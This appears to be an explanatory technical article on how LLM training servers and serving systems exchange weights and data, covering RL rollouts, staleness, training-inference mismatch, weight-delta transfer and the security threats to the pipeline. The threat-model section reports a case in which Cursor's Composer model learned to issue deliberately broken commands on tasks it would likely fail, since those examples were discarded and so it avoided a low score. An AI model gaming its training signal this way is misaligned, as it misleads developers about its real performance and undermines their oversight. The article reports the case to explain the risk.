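# Training servers and deployed language model services: how data and model updates move between them, and how the pipeline is secured

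## What a training server does and what a serving system does

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents run on such models. The companies that offer them usually have two kinds of machine, a training server that changes the model and a serving system that runs a finished copy to answer users. The training server sends new versions of the model to the serving system, which can send back records of what users asked and how they reacted to the answers. Anyone who tampers with either transfer may be able to change how the model behaves for all its users.

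### Weights and how training changes them

OpenAI describes a model as a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with code that interprets and uses them. A "7-billion-parameter model" has 7 billion such numbers. To answer a prompt, the software splits the text into tokens, pieces of roughly three-quarters of a word, and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. This calculation, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass, so in the simplest scheme a 500-word answer takes nearly 700 forward passes.

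Training starts with a forward pass too, but it goes on to measure how far the output was from what the developers wanted. A backward pass then retraces the calculation and works out a gradient for every weight: how much the error would change if that weight went up slightly. For this, the machine has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, which engineers call activations. Last comes the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights. One of the most popular, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* for the gradient and *v* for the gradient squared. Apart from a correction in the early steps, it applies this formula:

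new weight = old weight − η × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

Here η sets the size of the step and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight moves steadily if its gradient keeps the same sign and hardly moves if the sign keeps changing.

From time to time the training server saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. A checkpoint used to resume training must also hold Adam's two averages. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) puts a standard checkpoint of this kind at 12 bytes per weight, or 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. A serving system needs only the weights, and sometimes not even a full new set, because developers can leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The serving system keeps the main model and loads the adapter beside it.

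A serving system runs the model with an inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang. The engine keeps the weights in the memory of a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic, and runs forward passes for many users at once. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the engine loads the weights when the service starts, reads them on every forward pass and never modifies them.

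### Why a conversation leaves the weights alone

In an ordinary deployment, a chatbot does not learn from what people type as they type it, though people often assume it does. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compares the model to a function with no memory of its own: each reply depends on the weights and the text of the current conversation, and nothing carries over to a new one. He quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, on how the company served its Claude 3 models from tens of thousands of identical servers: "The model file never changes and is immutable once loaded." Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model it did a good job does not change its weights.

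Memory features work by changing the model's input, so they don't contradict this. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, saved short notes during a chat and added them to later chats. Since April 2025, a background process has also used past chats to write and revise the notes, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains. The notes still reach the model as context, which is text that accompanies the user's question.

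Let θ be a model's weights, *x* a question and *f* a fact. Memory leaves θ unchanged and gives the model a longer input, *f* followed by *x*. Training replaces θ with new weights, and the model must then answer from *x* alone. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) makes this comparison with a stream of 20 facts, training on them one at a time and checking whether the earlier ones remain usable.

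Changing a model's input can alter its behaviour considerably. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a model with fixed weights an external store of written lessons and had it attempt 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. Telling the model only whether it had passed or failed after each attempt raised its success rate to 1.6 times that of the same model without the store. Showing it the correct actions after a failure raised this to 2.6 times. The researchers work for a company that makes such a memory system, and the gains come from repeated attempts at the same tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about new tasks. They still show that a service can appear to learn while its weights stay fixed, so an unchanged model file doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, and stored memories need protection too.

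Some researchers are trying to let a model's weights change while it is being served. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update a subset of the weights while the model is answering. For now this is an exception. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the weights in large business deployments as frozen until engineers collect data, retrain and redeploy.

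### How much memory each job needs

A weight in 16-bit form takes up two bytes, so 7 billion of them need 14 GB. Serving requires that much, plus working space for the conversations in progress. Training needs about eight times as much before activations. The usual count goes back to Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, and assumes Adam and a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers:

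| Held in memory | Bytes per weight | 7 billion weights | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | Serving and training |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | Training |
| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB | Training |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 28 GB | Training |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB | Training |
| Total for serving | 2 | 14 GB | |
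| Total for training | 16 | 112 GB | |

The precise copy is there because many updates are too small for a 16-bit number to register.

Sixteen bytes per weight is a convention, and others count differently. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reach the same total with four 32-bit numbers per weight, then compress them to 7 bytes with no measurable loss of quality in their tests. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the precise copy of the weights and gets a minimum of 12 bytes, or 840 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. By these figures, training takes between 3.5 and 8 times the memory of 16-bit serving.

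Activations take additional memory, and the amount depends on how much text the server processes at once. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives 16 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model processing a single passage of 2,048 tokens. With larger batches, activations can take more memory than everything else combined. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, needed 24 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser but about 60 GB for activations, on a batch of 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each. Recomputing some of the activations instead of storing them reduced the 60 GB to about 8 GB but required a third more computation.

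One 80 GB GPU can serve a 7-billion-parameter model with memory to spare. Training the same model by the standard method takes more memory than that GPU has, so developers have to split the data held in memory across several chips, move part of it to slower memory or compress it.

### Why developers separate the two jobs

The simplest reason to separate training from serving is memory. If each of tens of thousands of servers had to be ready to train a model as well as answer requests, the company would pay for several times as much memory per server, and most of it would sit idle.

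Training and serving also differ in timing. Training processes large batches that developers have prepared, with nobody waiting for any particular result, while a serving system gets requests at unpredictable times from users who expect an answer within seconds. The same chips can alternate between the two jobs. *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of 16 open-source training libraries, describes a "colocated" arrangement in which the inference engine pauses while the training step runs. This saves chips during training, but it would not suit a public service, because users would get no answers during each training step.

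Training and serving have different hardware needs. Chips training one model together must keep exchanging results, and slow connections leave them idle. In a 2019 test by Rajbhandari and colleagues, a 40-billion-parameter model split across two machines ran at less than 5% of the chips' peak speed. Training therefore works best on clusters of uniform chips with fast connections. Copies of a finished model do not need to exchange data with each other, so a company can rent capacity for them in many data centres, on whatever suitable chips it can get.

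A training run may last days or weeks, and Hugging Face lists failing GPUs, exhausted memory and broken network connections among the things that interrupt it. A training server can then go back to its last checkpoint, but users notice at once when a serving system goes down. A serving system also needs to behave consistently. Benchmark results, safety tests and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) observes, and no longer describe the model in service once its weights change. New training can also overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. IBM's Gabe Goodhart adds in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users.

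Testing is probably the strongest reason to keep training and serving separate. Memory requirements are another, but better engineering is already reducing them. Even companies that update their models several times a day, such as the coding-tool maker Cursor, produce a fixed checkpoint and test it before putting it into service.

If training and serving run on separate networks, an intruder on a serving machine does not automatically gain access to the training data or the code that shapes the next model. But serving also creates a security risk because it puts the weights in far more places. Jain and colleagues contrast the few closely managed clusters used for training, where the weights keep changing, with the rented machines used for serving, which hold identical, unchanging copies for long periods.

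### Three cycles of data and weights

Weights go out and data comes back at three different speeds.

The fastest cycle runs inside training, without users. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a score called the reward determines which attempts training should make more likely. Developers often use separate rollout servers to generate the attempts, running the same kind of inference engine as a public service. The training server sends updated weights to the rollout servers, which send back the recorded attempts, called rollouts, for training. One cycle takes seconds to hours, nearly all of it spent generating rollouts. In a Hugging Face example, generating a batch of 512 rollouts on a single GPU takes about 3 minutes for short answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.7 hours for long answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. Sending the new weights typically takes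 less than a second. Because the training and rollout servers work at their own pace, some rollouts come from weights that are already out of date.

When a model learns from live use, the training server sends a new checkpoint or adapter to the serving system, which sends back conversations, ratings and other signs of satisfaction. Each round takes hours to weeks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version of its Composer coding model about every five hours. For its Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. Meta has updated its social chat characters more slowly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* eight versions deployed after the July 2024 launch, each of which went through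 a seven-day comparison on live users.

Full releases come weeks or months apart. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, for example, dates GPT-5.5 to April 2026, GPT-5.6 to July and GPT-6 to early September. For each release, a complete new set of weights leaves the training cluster, goes through testing and replaces or joins the old model across the whole service. The data that comes back is more mixed and arrives more slowly. It includes usage logs, feedback and reports of failures, some of which may enter the training data for a later model if the company's terms allow it.

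The cycles overlap. A full release may follow thousands of exchanges with rollout servers, and smaller updates from live use may come after it. Speed matters for security because a five-hour cycle leaves much less time to notice bad data or a bad model than a three-month one.

### What needs protection, and from whom

Security engineers usually divide the problem into confidentiality, integrity and availability. All three apply to weights and to data.

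Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something. A thief who copies the weights can run the model, or retrain it, without paying for its development. The data may include private conversations, company code and the tests that developers use to judge their models. Integrity means that nobody has changed something without permission. The model in service must be the one the developers trained and approved, and the examples and ratings in the data must be what they appear to be. Availability means that authorised users can use something when they need it. Losing a checkpoint can mean repeating weeks of training, and a broken update channel can leave a faulty model in service.

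These can fail separately. An attacker who plants false ratings may damage the integrity of the next model without ever seeing a single weight.

Outsiders start with no authorised access. They may break in over the internet, or rent machines in the target's data centre and try to access the target's memory. Jain and colleagues also consider people who gain physical access to a server and attach a device that reads the data passing between its chips.

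Users already have some access to the service because it accepts their text. If a company trains its model on data from live use, users' messages and ratings can also become training data, and a group of users could work together to try to influence the training.

Suppliers include cloud companies, chip makers, firms that provide or label data, and developers of the software packages the pipeline depends on. A supplier may be hostile or may itself have been attacked. Jain and colleagues cite the XZ Utils backdoor, malicious code hidden in a compression package, as an example of how one compromised component can open a path into a server.

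Insiders are employees and contractors with legitimate access. Some can copy a checkpoint, change the training code or approve a release, so a defence that only blocks outsiders will not stop them.

A model that can run code also belongs on the list. A coding model may read files and execute commands during training as well as in service, and training can reinforce any behaviour that earns a better score, including behaviour that exploits a fault in the pipeline. In a mild case at Cursor, the training process originally discarded examples in which the model, Composer, issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures. The behaviour came from ordinary training and a fault in how the pipeline selected its data, with no intruder involved.

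## How a training server works with separate machines that generate text

In the fastest of the three cycles, the training server sends weights to separate rollout servers and receives rollouts back. Engineers have to keep both sets of chips busy without letting the two copies of the model differ too much.

### One training step

A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts with one another. In an example from Hugging Face, the rollout servers receive 64 prompts and generate eight answers to each, for a total of 512 rollouts. They also record the probability the model assigned to each token it chose.

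Next, a program scores each rollout. For a maths problem, it can compare the final answer with the known one. For a coding task, it can run the project's own tests inside a temporary container, which carries security risks. In Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, passing the tests earns 1, failing earns 0 and a malformed command earns −0.1. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate judge model that, on some tasks, reviews the rollouts that passed and can overrule the pass. If the judge does not respond, the system can treat the rollout as failed so that unreviewed work earns no reward.

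The scored rollouts go into a buffer, a temporary store from which the training server takes its batches. The training server calculates each rollout's advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the average for its group. If three of eight answers are right, the average is 0.375, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.625 and a wrong one −0.375. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Poolside therefore removed tasks that its starting checkpoint had always or never solved.

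The training server sends the new weights to the rollout servers, and the next step begins.

### One set of GPUs or two

Alternating between training and generation on the same GPUs requires fewer chips, and the new weights barely have to move. But training then has to wait for generation. In Hugging Face's example, a batch has 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each, or about 16 million tokens. One H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU, generates roughly 1,200 tokens a second across all its rollouts with a 32-billion-parameter model, so the batch takes 3.7 hours. Eight H100s would still need about 28 minutes to generate the batch for each training step.

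Adding GPUs helps less than this arithmetic suggests, because rollouts vary widely in length. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that in some tasks the 99th-percentile length was ten times the median. Towards the end of a batch, most GPUs have little left to do while a few very long answers finish. Generation took up to 83.1% of the total time in the reasoning tasks the paper measured.

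Generation takes a smaller share of the time when the model works with outside software. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks. The average step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, training 23% and starting the test environments 15%. When some environments failed, the average step rose to 513 seconds, and starting the environments took 78% of the rollout time.

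With two pools of GPUs, the training server can work on one batch while the rollout servers generate the next. The pools can also use different chips. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H800, but it reads from memory slightly faster and costs about a third as much per hour. The speed of generating a long answer depends mostly on memory speed. On a maths task, six H20s took 49% to 79% as long as two H800s, which cost the same in total. The H800s were faster on a game with many short turns, where the model must keep processing a growing history.

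Two pools can still cost more than one if each has to wait for the other. Wu, Cao and colleagues, in *WEAVE*, replayed two weeks of work from a company's cluster and found that a plain two-pool arrangement cost $940 an hour, against $710 for shared GPUs. Their scheduler, also called WEAVE, fills the gaps with other jobs, so that one model trains while another generates. On 328 H20s and 328 H800s, this cut the cost to about $510 an hour. Each job still waits for its own new weights, so no rollout comes from out-of-date weights. The method needs several suitable jobs at once, which a company training one large model may not have.

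### Stale rollouts and three remedies

A single job can avoid most of the waiting if the rollout servers keep generating text with the weights they have, but the rollouts can then be stale. For example, a training server that has reached version 12 may train on a rollout from version 9, which is three updates old. A little staleness usually does no harm, but too much can make training unstable.

One way to reduce staleness is to limit the buffer. Some of the libraries in Hugging Face's survey let generation run a single batch ahead of training, others allow several batches, and a few set no limit. Data can still be stale with a small buffer, because the model may be updated several times before a long rollout finishes and enters the buffer. At Reflection AI, the largest source of staleness was the difference in model version between rollouts in the same group. A group cannot be used for training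 until its slowest rollout finishes, so the rollouts that finish early become stale while they wait.

Another remedy is to label each rollout with the model version that generated it and drop any that are too old. This is simple but throws away work. Poolside set the limit at ten updates and sent out new weights after every second update. With two to three rollout GPUs for each training GPU, it never reached the limit. Gao and colleagues allowed a lag of one version. Allowing two sped up learning at first, but training took longer to reach the target score. Even a limit of six shortened the average step by a factor of at most 1.22.

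Each rollout needs its own label, because a check on the whole batch can miss old rollouts. Some training methods keep most of the successes and discard many of the failures. Hugging Face points out that the remaining rollouts then tend to come from easy prompts issued earlier, so they can be older than the average rollout in the buffer.

The third remedy keeps stale rollouts but changes how much each token counts, a technique called importance sampling. It multiplies the token's effect on the update by this ratio:

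r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

Here *s* is the text so far and *a* is the next token. π_old is the probability of that token under the weights used to generate it, and π_new is its probability under the current weights.

Suppose the old weights chose between tokens A and B with equal probability, and the new weights would choose A 80% of the time. Among 100 old samples there are about 50 of each. The ratio of new to old probability is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. Weighting each sample by its ratio makes the 50 As count as 80 and the 50 Bs as 20, which is the mix the new weights would have produced.

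Rare tokens can have very large ratios. If a token's probability rose from 0.1% to 5%, its ratio is 50, so a single chance appearance counts as much as 50 ordinary tokens. Most systems therefore cap the ratio. Poolside's cap is 5, so this token would count as much as five ordinary tokens. The cap makes training steadier, but the correction is no longer exact.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another limit of reweighting. The ratio corrects the choice of the next token but takes the preceding text as given, even though the new weights might never have generated it. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an answer, but that product can quickly become extreme. For example, a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000.

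Engineers can use the effective sample size, (Σr)² / Σr², to track how much information is left after reweighting. In the example with A and B, it is 100² / 136, or about 74, so the 100 old samples carry about as much information as 74 fresh ones. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on rollouts from weights that never changed. Reweighting kept the model close to one trained on fresh rollouts until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual number of samples. Sending new weights at that point, along with other corrections, prevented later collapses. This suggests that systems should decide when to send new weights partly by measuring the rollouts, since a fixed number of updates between sends may be too many in one run and needlessly few in another.

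### When new weights arrive halfway through an answer

The training server may finish an update while the inference engine is still partway through a long answer. The engine stores intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The update creates a problem because those cached results came from the old weights.

PipelineRL, a library from ServiceNow, swaps the weights between one token and the next, pausing generation for a few milliseconds. Beam's rollout servers also switch weights in the middle of an answer, but keep the old cache until the model's next turn, when they recompute it. Until then, they run the new weights on intermediate results computed with the old ones, a combination that no saved checkpoint would reproduce. Reflection AI therefore records which version of the weights produced each token.

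RollArt pauses generation, loads the new weights, rebuilds the cache and continues the answer. Rebuilding the cache takes extra computation but removes intermediate results from the old weights. Poolside also clears the cache at every update, and it ensures that each step of a rollout uses only one version of the weights, although a rollout with many steps may use several.

Other systems avoid changing weights while the engine is generating text. AReaL, from Ant Group, stops issuing new tasks and lets the current ones finish before it updates. This discards no text, but it leaves GPUs idle until the longest answer is done. SkyRL and SLIME abort the requests, update the weights, and send the unfinished text back to the engine to continue.

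Sheng and colleagues argue against mixing model versions in one answer, because rebuilding the cache uses GPU time and, in their experiments, mixing slowed learning. In their system, Laminar, each answer uses one version from start to finish. Intermediate machines hold the latest weights in ordinary memory, and a rollout server fetches them each time it finishes a batch. If several servers have only a few long answers left, Laminar moves those answers onto one or two machines so the others can update. Combining the answers adds little time, because a GPU generates the next token for 64 answers almost as quickly as for eight.

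Beam kept improving through four weeks of training with mid-answer version swaps, so mixing versions doesn't prevent learning. But one run isn't enough to tell whether it would have learned faster if a single version had written each answer.

### How much time the newer systems save

The measured gains depend heavily on what each system is compared with:

| System | GPUs | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
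| Laminar | Up to 1,024 | Earlier systems, with and without overlap | Up to 5.48 times the training throughput |
| RollArt | 128 | Improved system without overlap | Steps 2.05 times as fast |
| RollArt | 128 | Generation one batch ahead | Steps 1.35 times as fast |
| RollArt | 128 | AReaL's design | Steps 1.31 times as fast |
| WEAVE | 656 | Plain two pools | Cost lower by a factor of 1.84 |
| WEAVE | 656 | Shared GPUs | Cost lower by a factor of 1.38 |

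Laminar's figure of 5.48 is its best case, so it is a poor guide to a typical job. RollArt's comparisons are stricter in one respect, because Gao and colleagues built all three alternatives into their own software and gave them several of RollArt's other improvements. RollArt also ran on a mix of chips that cost about 17% less per hour. In the same tests, generating one batch ahead made steps 1.52 times as fast as no overlap. Most of the benefit therefore came from running generation and training at the same time, and the more elaborate scheduling added a further factor of 1.35.

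Even in large deployments, training GPUs sometimes wait for rollouts. Alibaba used RollArt for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, with five generation GPUs for each training GPU. The training GPUs were idle for up to 62% of an iteration because too few rollouts had arrived. Beam's training jobs had a similar ratio, with up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation, and processed more than 80 million rollouts.

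### Why the same weights can give different probabilities

The rollout server and the training server can compute different results even when both have the latest weights. They usually run different software, which rounds numbers at slightly different points. The order of addition also affects rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 256 go up in steps of 2, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when the number of requests it is processing changes.

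Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but some change which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model solving a maths problem. The rollout software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software, with identical weights, gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line. In a smaller model, the two programs' probabilities for the same token occasionally differed by a factor of about 2.7.

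The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. A rounding difference can cause the two calculations to use different experts for the same token.

To test whether this mismatch affects training, the researchers built VeXact, a rollout engine whose probabilities exactly match those of the training software. Using 64 H100s, they trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths problems, once with VeXact and once with the standard engine, vLLM. With vLLM, the average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it kept rising and reached 0.753. Only the rollout engine differed between the runs, so the mismatch alone was enough to make training fail.

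The same team tested two ways of obtaining π_old on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When the training software recalculated it, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps and eventually to almost zero. Using the probabilities recorded by the rollout server avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. VeXact held it at about 0.93. Recalculated probabilities come from software that did not generate the text. Recorded probabilities solve that problem, but the training server still improves the model as computed by its own software, and the improvement may not carry over to the rollout server. The standard estimates of how far the model has moved, which are usually used to detect trouble, can also miss the problem. In the recalculation run, they stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

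### Which fixes work

The most direct fix is to make the calculations match, as VeXact does, but doing every addition in a set order makes the software slower. A partial fix for mixture-of-experts models is to record which experts the rollout server used and have the training server use the same ones. Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek did this for its V3.2 model, and Reflection AI did it for Beam.

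Both companies also record which tokens the rollout server was allowed to choose from. Engines often exclude the least likely tokens before choosing one. If the excluded tokens make up 10% of the probability, a token with a probability of 0.45 has a 0.50 chance of selection, and the training server needs to use 0.50.

Lower precision on the rollout servers saves memory but can increase their mismatch with the training server. Poolside tested 8-bit weights on its rollout servers and saw a larger mismatch but no harm to training. It still used 16-bit weights for the final runs because it could not predict how 8-bit weights would affect training over many days.

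If a mismatch remains, training can correct for it with a ratio like the one used for staleness. In the VeXact experiments, the method that came closest to the exact engine capped the ratio for individual tokens and rejected whole answers whose total mismatch was too large. This method discards some useful rollouts, and the experiments mostly involved maths.

Yu and colleagues found a flaw in using one cap for every token. Suppose the training software puts the odds of a token at three times what the rollout software does. If the training software gives the token a probability of 0.1, the ratio is 2.8, but at 0.99 it is only 1.02. A fixed cap of 2 would cut the first and miss the second, although the two programs disagree equally in both cases. Their alternative lowers the cap as the model becomes more confident:

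cap = 1 + λ(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the training software assigns to the token, and λ sets how strict the cap is. On three mixture-of-experts models, this gave the best average score over five maths benchmarks among the methods compared.

Staleness and rounding often occur together, and a single ratio may not show how much each contributes. Li and colleagues separate them by calculating one extra probability. Suppose the rollout server recorded 0.20 for a token, and the training software gives 0.25 with the old weights and 0.30 with the current weights. The total ratio is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Rounding accounts for a factor of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 and staleness for 0.30/0.25 = 1.2.

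Separating the two problems matters because they respond to different treatments. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 steps, using rollouts either from 8-bit weights or from weights that never changed. Besides the capped ratio, they tested score centering, which removes the part of the update that comes from the gap between the two sets of probabilities rather than from which answers were better. The model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training on fresh, full-precision rollouts.

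| Correction | 8-bit rollouts | Stale rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering completely removed the effect of 8-bit rounding, probably because the rounding error stays about the same size throughout training. Staleness grows with every update, and no correction in the table fully made up for it. The test was harsh, since the rollouts ended up about 40 updates behind, four times the most Poolside would accept. Still, the results are a good reason to keep sending new weights often and to treat reweighting as a supplement.

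## How new weights are sent from trainer to server

Rollout servers may need new weights every few minutes, and a full copy of a large model can be hundreds of gigabytes or more. A fast network inside a data centre can deliver a copy in seconds, but sending one between two data centres can take more than an hour. Several recent systems therefore send only the weights that changed, usually 1% to 2% of the total.

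### Sending the whole model

The simplest method is to save a checkpoint to a shared disk and have the inference engine load it. According to LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds*, this takes several minutes for a one-byte-per-weight version of Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights.

Open-source training systems more often broadcast the weights with NCCL, Nvidia's library for exchanging data between GPUs. Each training GPU holds only part of the model, so the GPUs first assemble complete matrices. A few of them then send the matrices to every rollout GPU, which keeps the part it needs and discards the rest. If the rollout side spreads the model's experts over 32 GPUs, each GPU receives 32 times as many expert weights as it keeps. Updating Kimi K2 this way took 53 seconds. All the GPUs also have to take part at once, so one slow machine delays the others, and adding a machine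 means setting up the group again.

With point-to-point transfer, the training machines prepare the exact piece that each rollout GPU needs and write it straight into that GPU's memory. They use RDMA, a network feature that bypasses the receiving machine's processor. Kimi K2 then takes 7.2 seconds, although each training process needs an extra 32 GB of ordinary memory to prepare the pieces. LMSYS timed both methods on H100 machines, with generation paused throughout:

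| Model | Weights | Broadcast | Point-to-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 9 billion | 0.69 s | 0.71 s |
| GLM-4.7-9B-Flash | 30 billion | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 10.8 s | 3.2 s |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 58.3 s | 8.5 s |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 53.3 s | 7.2 s |

Point-to-point transfer pays off for the largest models. For the 30-billion-parameter one, preparing the pieces took longer than the direct transfers saved.

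These times depend on a very fast network. In tests for *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), turning off RDMA cut each machine's bandwidth from about 280 GB to 23 GB a second, and a full broadcast of a 106-billion-parameter model took 45.6 seconds. Transfers over long distances take much longer. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the time for a full transfer between two Amazon cloud regions as 12.5 minutes for a 120-billion-parameter model and 87.5 minutes for a trillion-parameter model.

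If training changes only a LoRA adapter, the training server can send just the adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 adds two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, with 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% of the original 16.8 million. At that ratio, the adapter for a 14 GB model is about 110 MB and takes about two seconds to send at 400 megabits a second. Nearly every weight in an adapter changes at each step, so Hu and colleagues send adapters whole. The drawback is that training can change the model only in ways a small adapter can express.

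### Upload, pause, update, resume

Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes an update sequence that keeps most of the transfer out of the pause:

1. Upload: the training server writes the changed weights to a file and uploads it to cloud storage. The rollout server keeps generating with the old weights.
2. Pause: the training server tells the inference engine to stop generating.
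3. Update: the training server sends the file's location, and the engine downloads the file and applies the changes.
4. Resume: the engine starts generating again with the new weights.

In one logged update, the sequence took 9.4 seconds but stopped generation for only 1.1 seconds. A broadcast would have stopped generation for the whole transfer.

The engine downloads the file during the pause, so a slow connection makes the pause longer. Jiang and colleagues avoid this in asynchronous training by having the rollout machines download and unpack the changes while still generating. The machines then finish their current requests and pause only to apply them.

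vLLM's *Weight Transfer* divides the update itself into smaller steps. The training server announces an update, sends the weights in one or more batches, and then calls a "finish" function. The engine does any remaining processing at that point, and it can record a new version number. Anyone who can call these functions can replace the model, a risk that a later section covers.

### Why most 16-bit weights stay the same

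A reinforcement learning step changes almost every weight in the training server's 32-bit copy. In Hu and colleagues' tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, each step changed more than 99% of the 32-bit weights but only about 0.6% of the 16-bit weights. The other changes were too small to remain after rounding to 16 bits.

The 16-bit format in these tests is bfloat16, or bf16. It has seven bits for the fractional part of a number, which gives 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. A weight of 0.019 lies between 2⁻⁶ (0.015625) and 2⁻⁵ (0.03125), so neighbouring values there are this far apart:

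2⁻⁶ / 128 = 2⁻¹³ ≈ 0.000122

Every number within half that distance of a bf16 value, about 0.000061, rounds to it.

A typical learning rate η for reinforcement learning is 0.000003. Adam's formula cancels out the size of the gradients, so its steps are usually about η or smaller. Starting from the centre of a rounding interval, the weight needs about 0.000061 / 0.000003 ≈ 20 updates in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes. The small updates add up in the 32-bit copy, and the rollout server receives them as a single jump when the total crosses the boundary.

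Few weights start exactly at the centre of their rounding interval. The bf16 value nearest to 0.019 is about 0.01904, so a precise copy at 0.019 would need about 6 updates downwards or 35 upwards before its bf16 value changed. If the precise copies are spread evenly across their intervals and each moves by 0.000003, about 2.5% of them (0.000003 / 0.000122) cross a boundary in one step. Most measurements are lower, probably because real gradients often change sign, which makes Adam's steps smaller.

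Hugging Face uses 0.019 as its typical weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found somewhat smaller median weights in five models, from 0.0098 to 0.0177. Near 0.01, bf16 values are twice as close together as they are near 0.019, so about ten updates are enough to change the stored weight.

They also proved an upper limit on the size of one Adam step:

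largest step = η × √((1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂))

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from Adam's two averages. With the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the limit is 10η, or 0.00003. For a weight of 0.019, this is half the distance from the centre to the boundary, so even the largest possible step from the centre would leave the 16-bit value unchanged.

Hugging Face tried to predict which weights would change from the Adam optimizer's running averages, but this identified only about 30% of them. Its software therefore compares the 16-bit weights before and after each step. It has to compare individual weights because skipping whole matrices would save very little. Hu and colleagues found at least one changed weight in about 95% of the model's tensors, the matrices and other arrays that hold its weights.

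### How PULSE encodes the changes

PULSE, Miahi and Belilovsky's method, turns two successive versions of the weights into a delta:

1. Compare the new 16-bit weights with the previous version, bit by bit, and list the positions that differ.
2. Copy the new value at each of those positions.
3. Sort the positions and replace each one with its distance from the one before. For example, 1,000, 1,007 and 1,120 become 1,000, 7 and 113.
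4. Store these distances in one or two bytes each instead of four.
5. Compress the result with zstd, a general-purpose compression program.
6. Attach a checksum of the complete new weights. A checksum is a short number calculated from the data, and the method PULSE uses, SHA-256, gives a different one if even a single bit changes.

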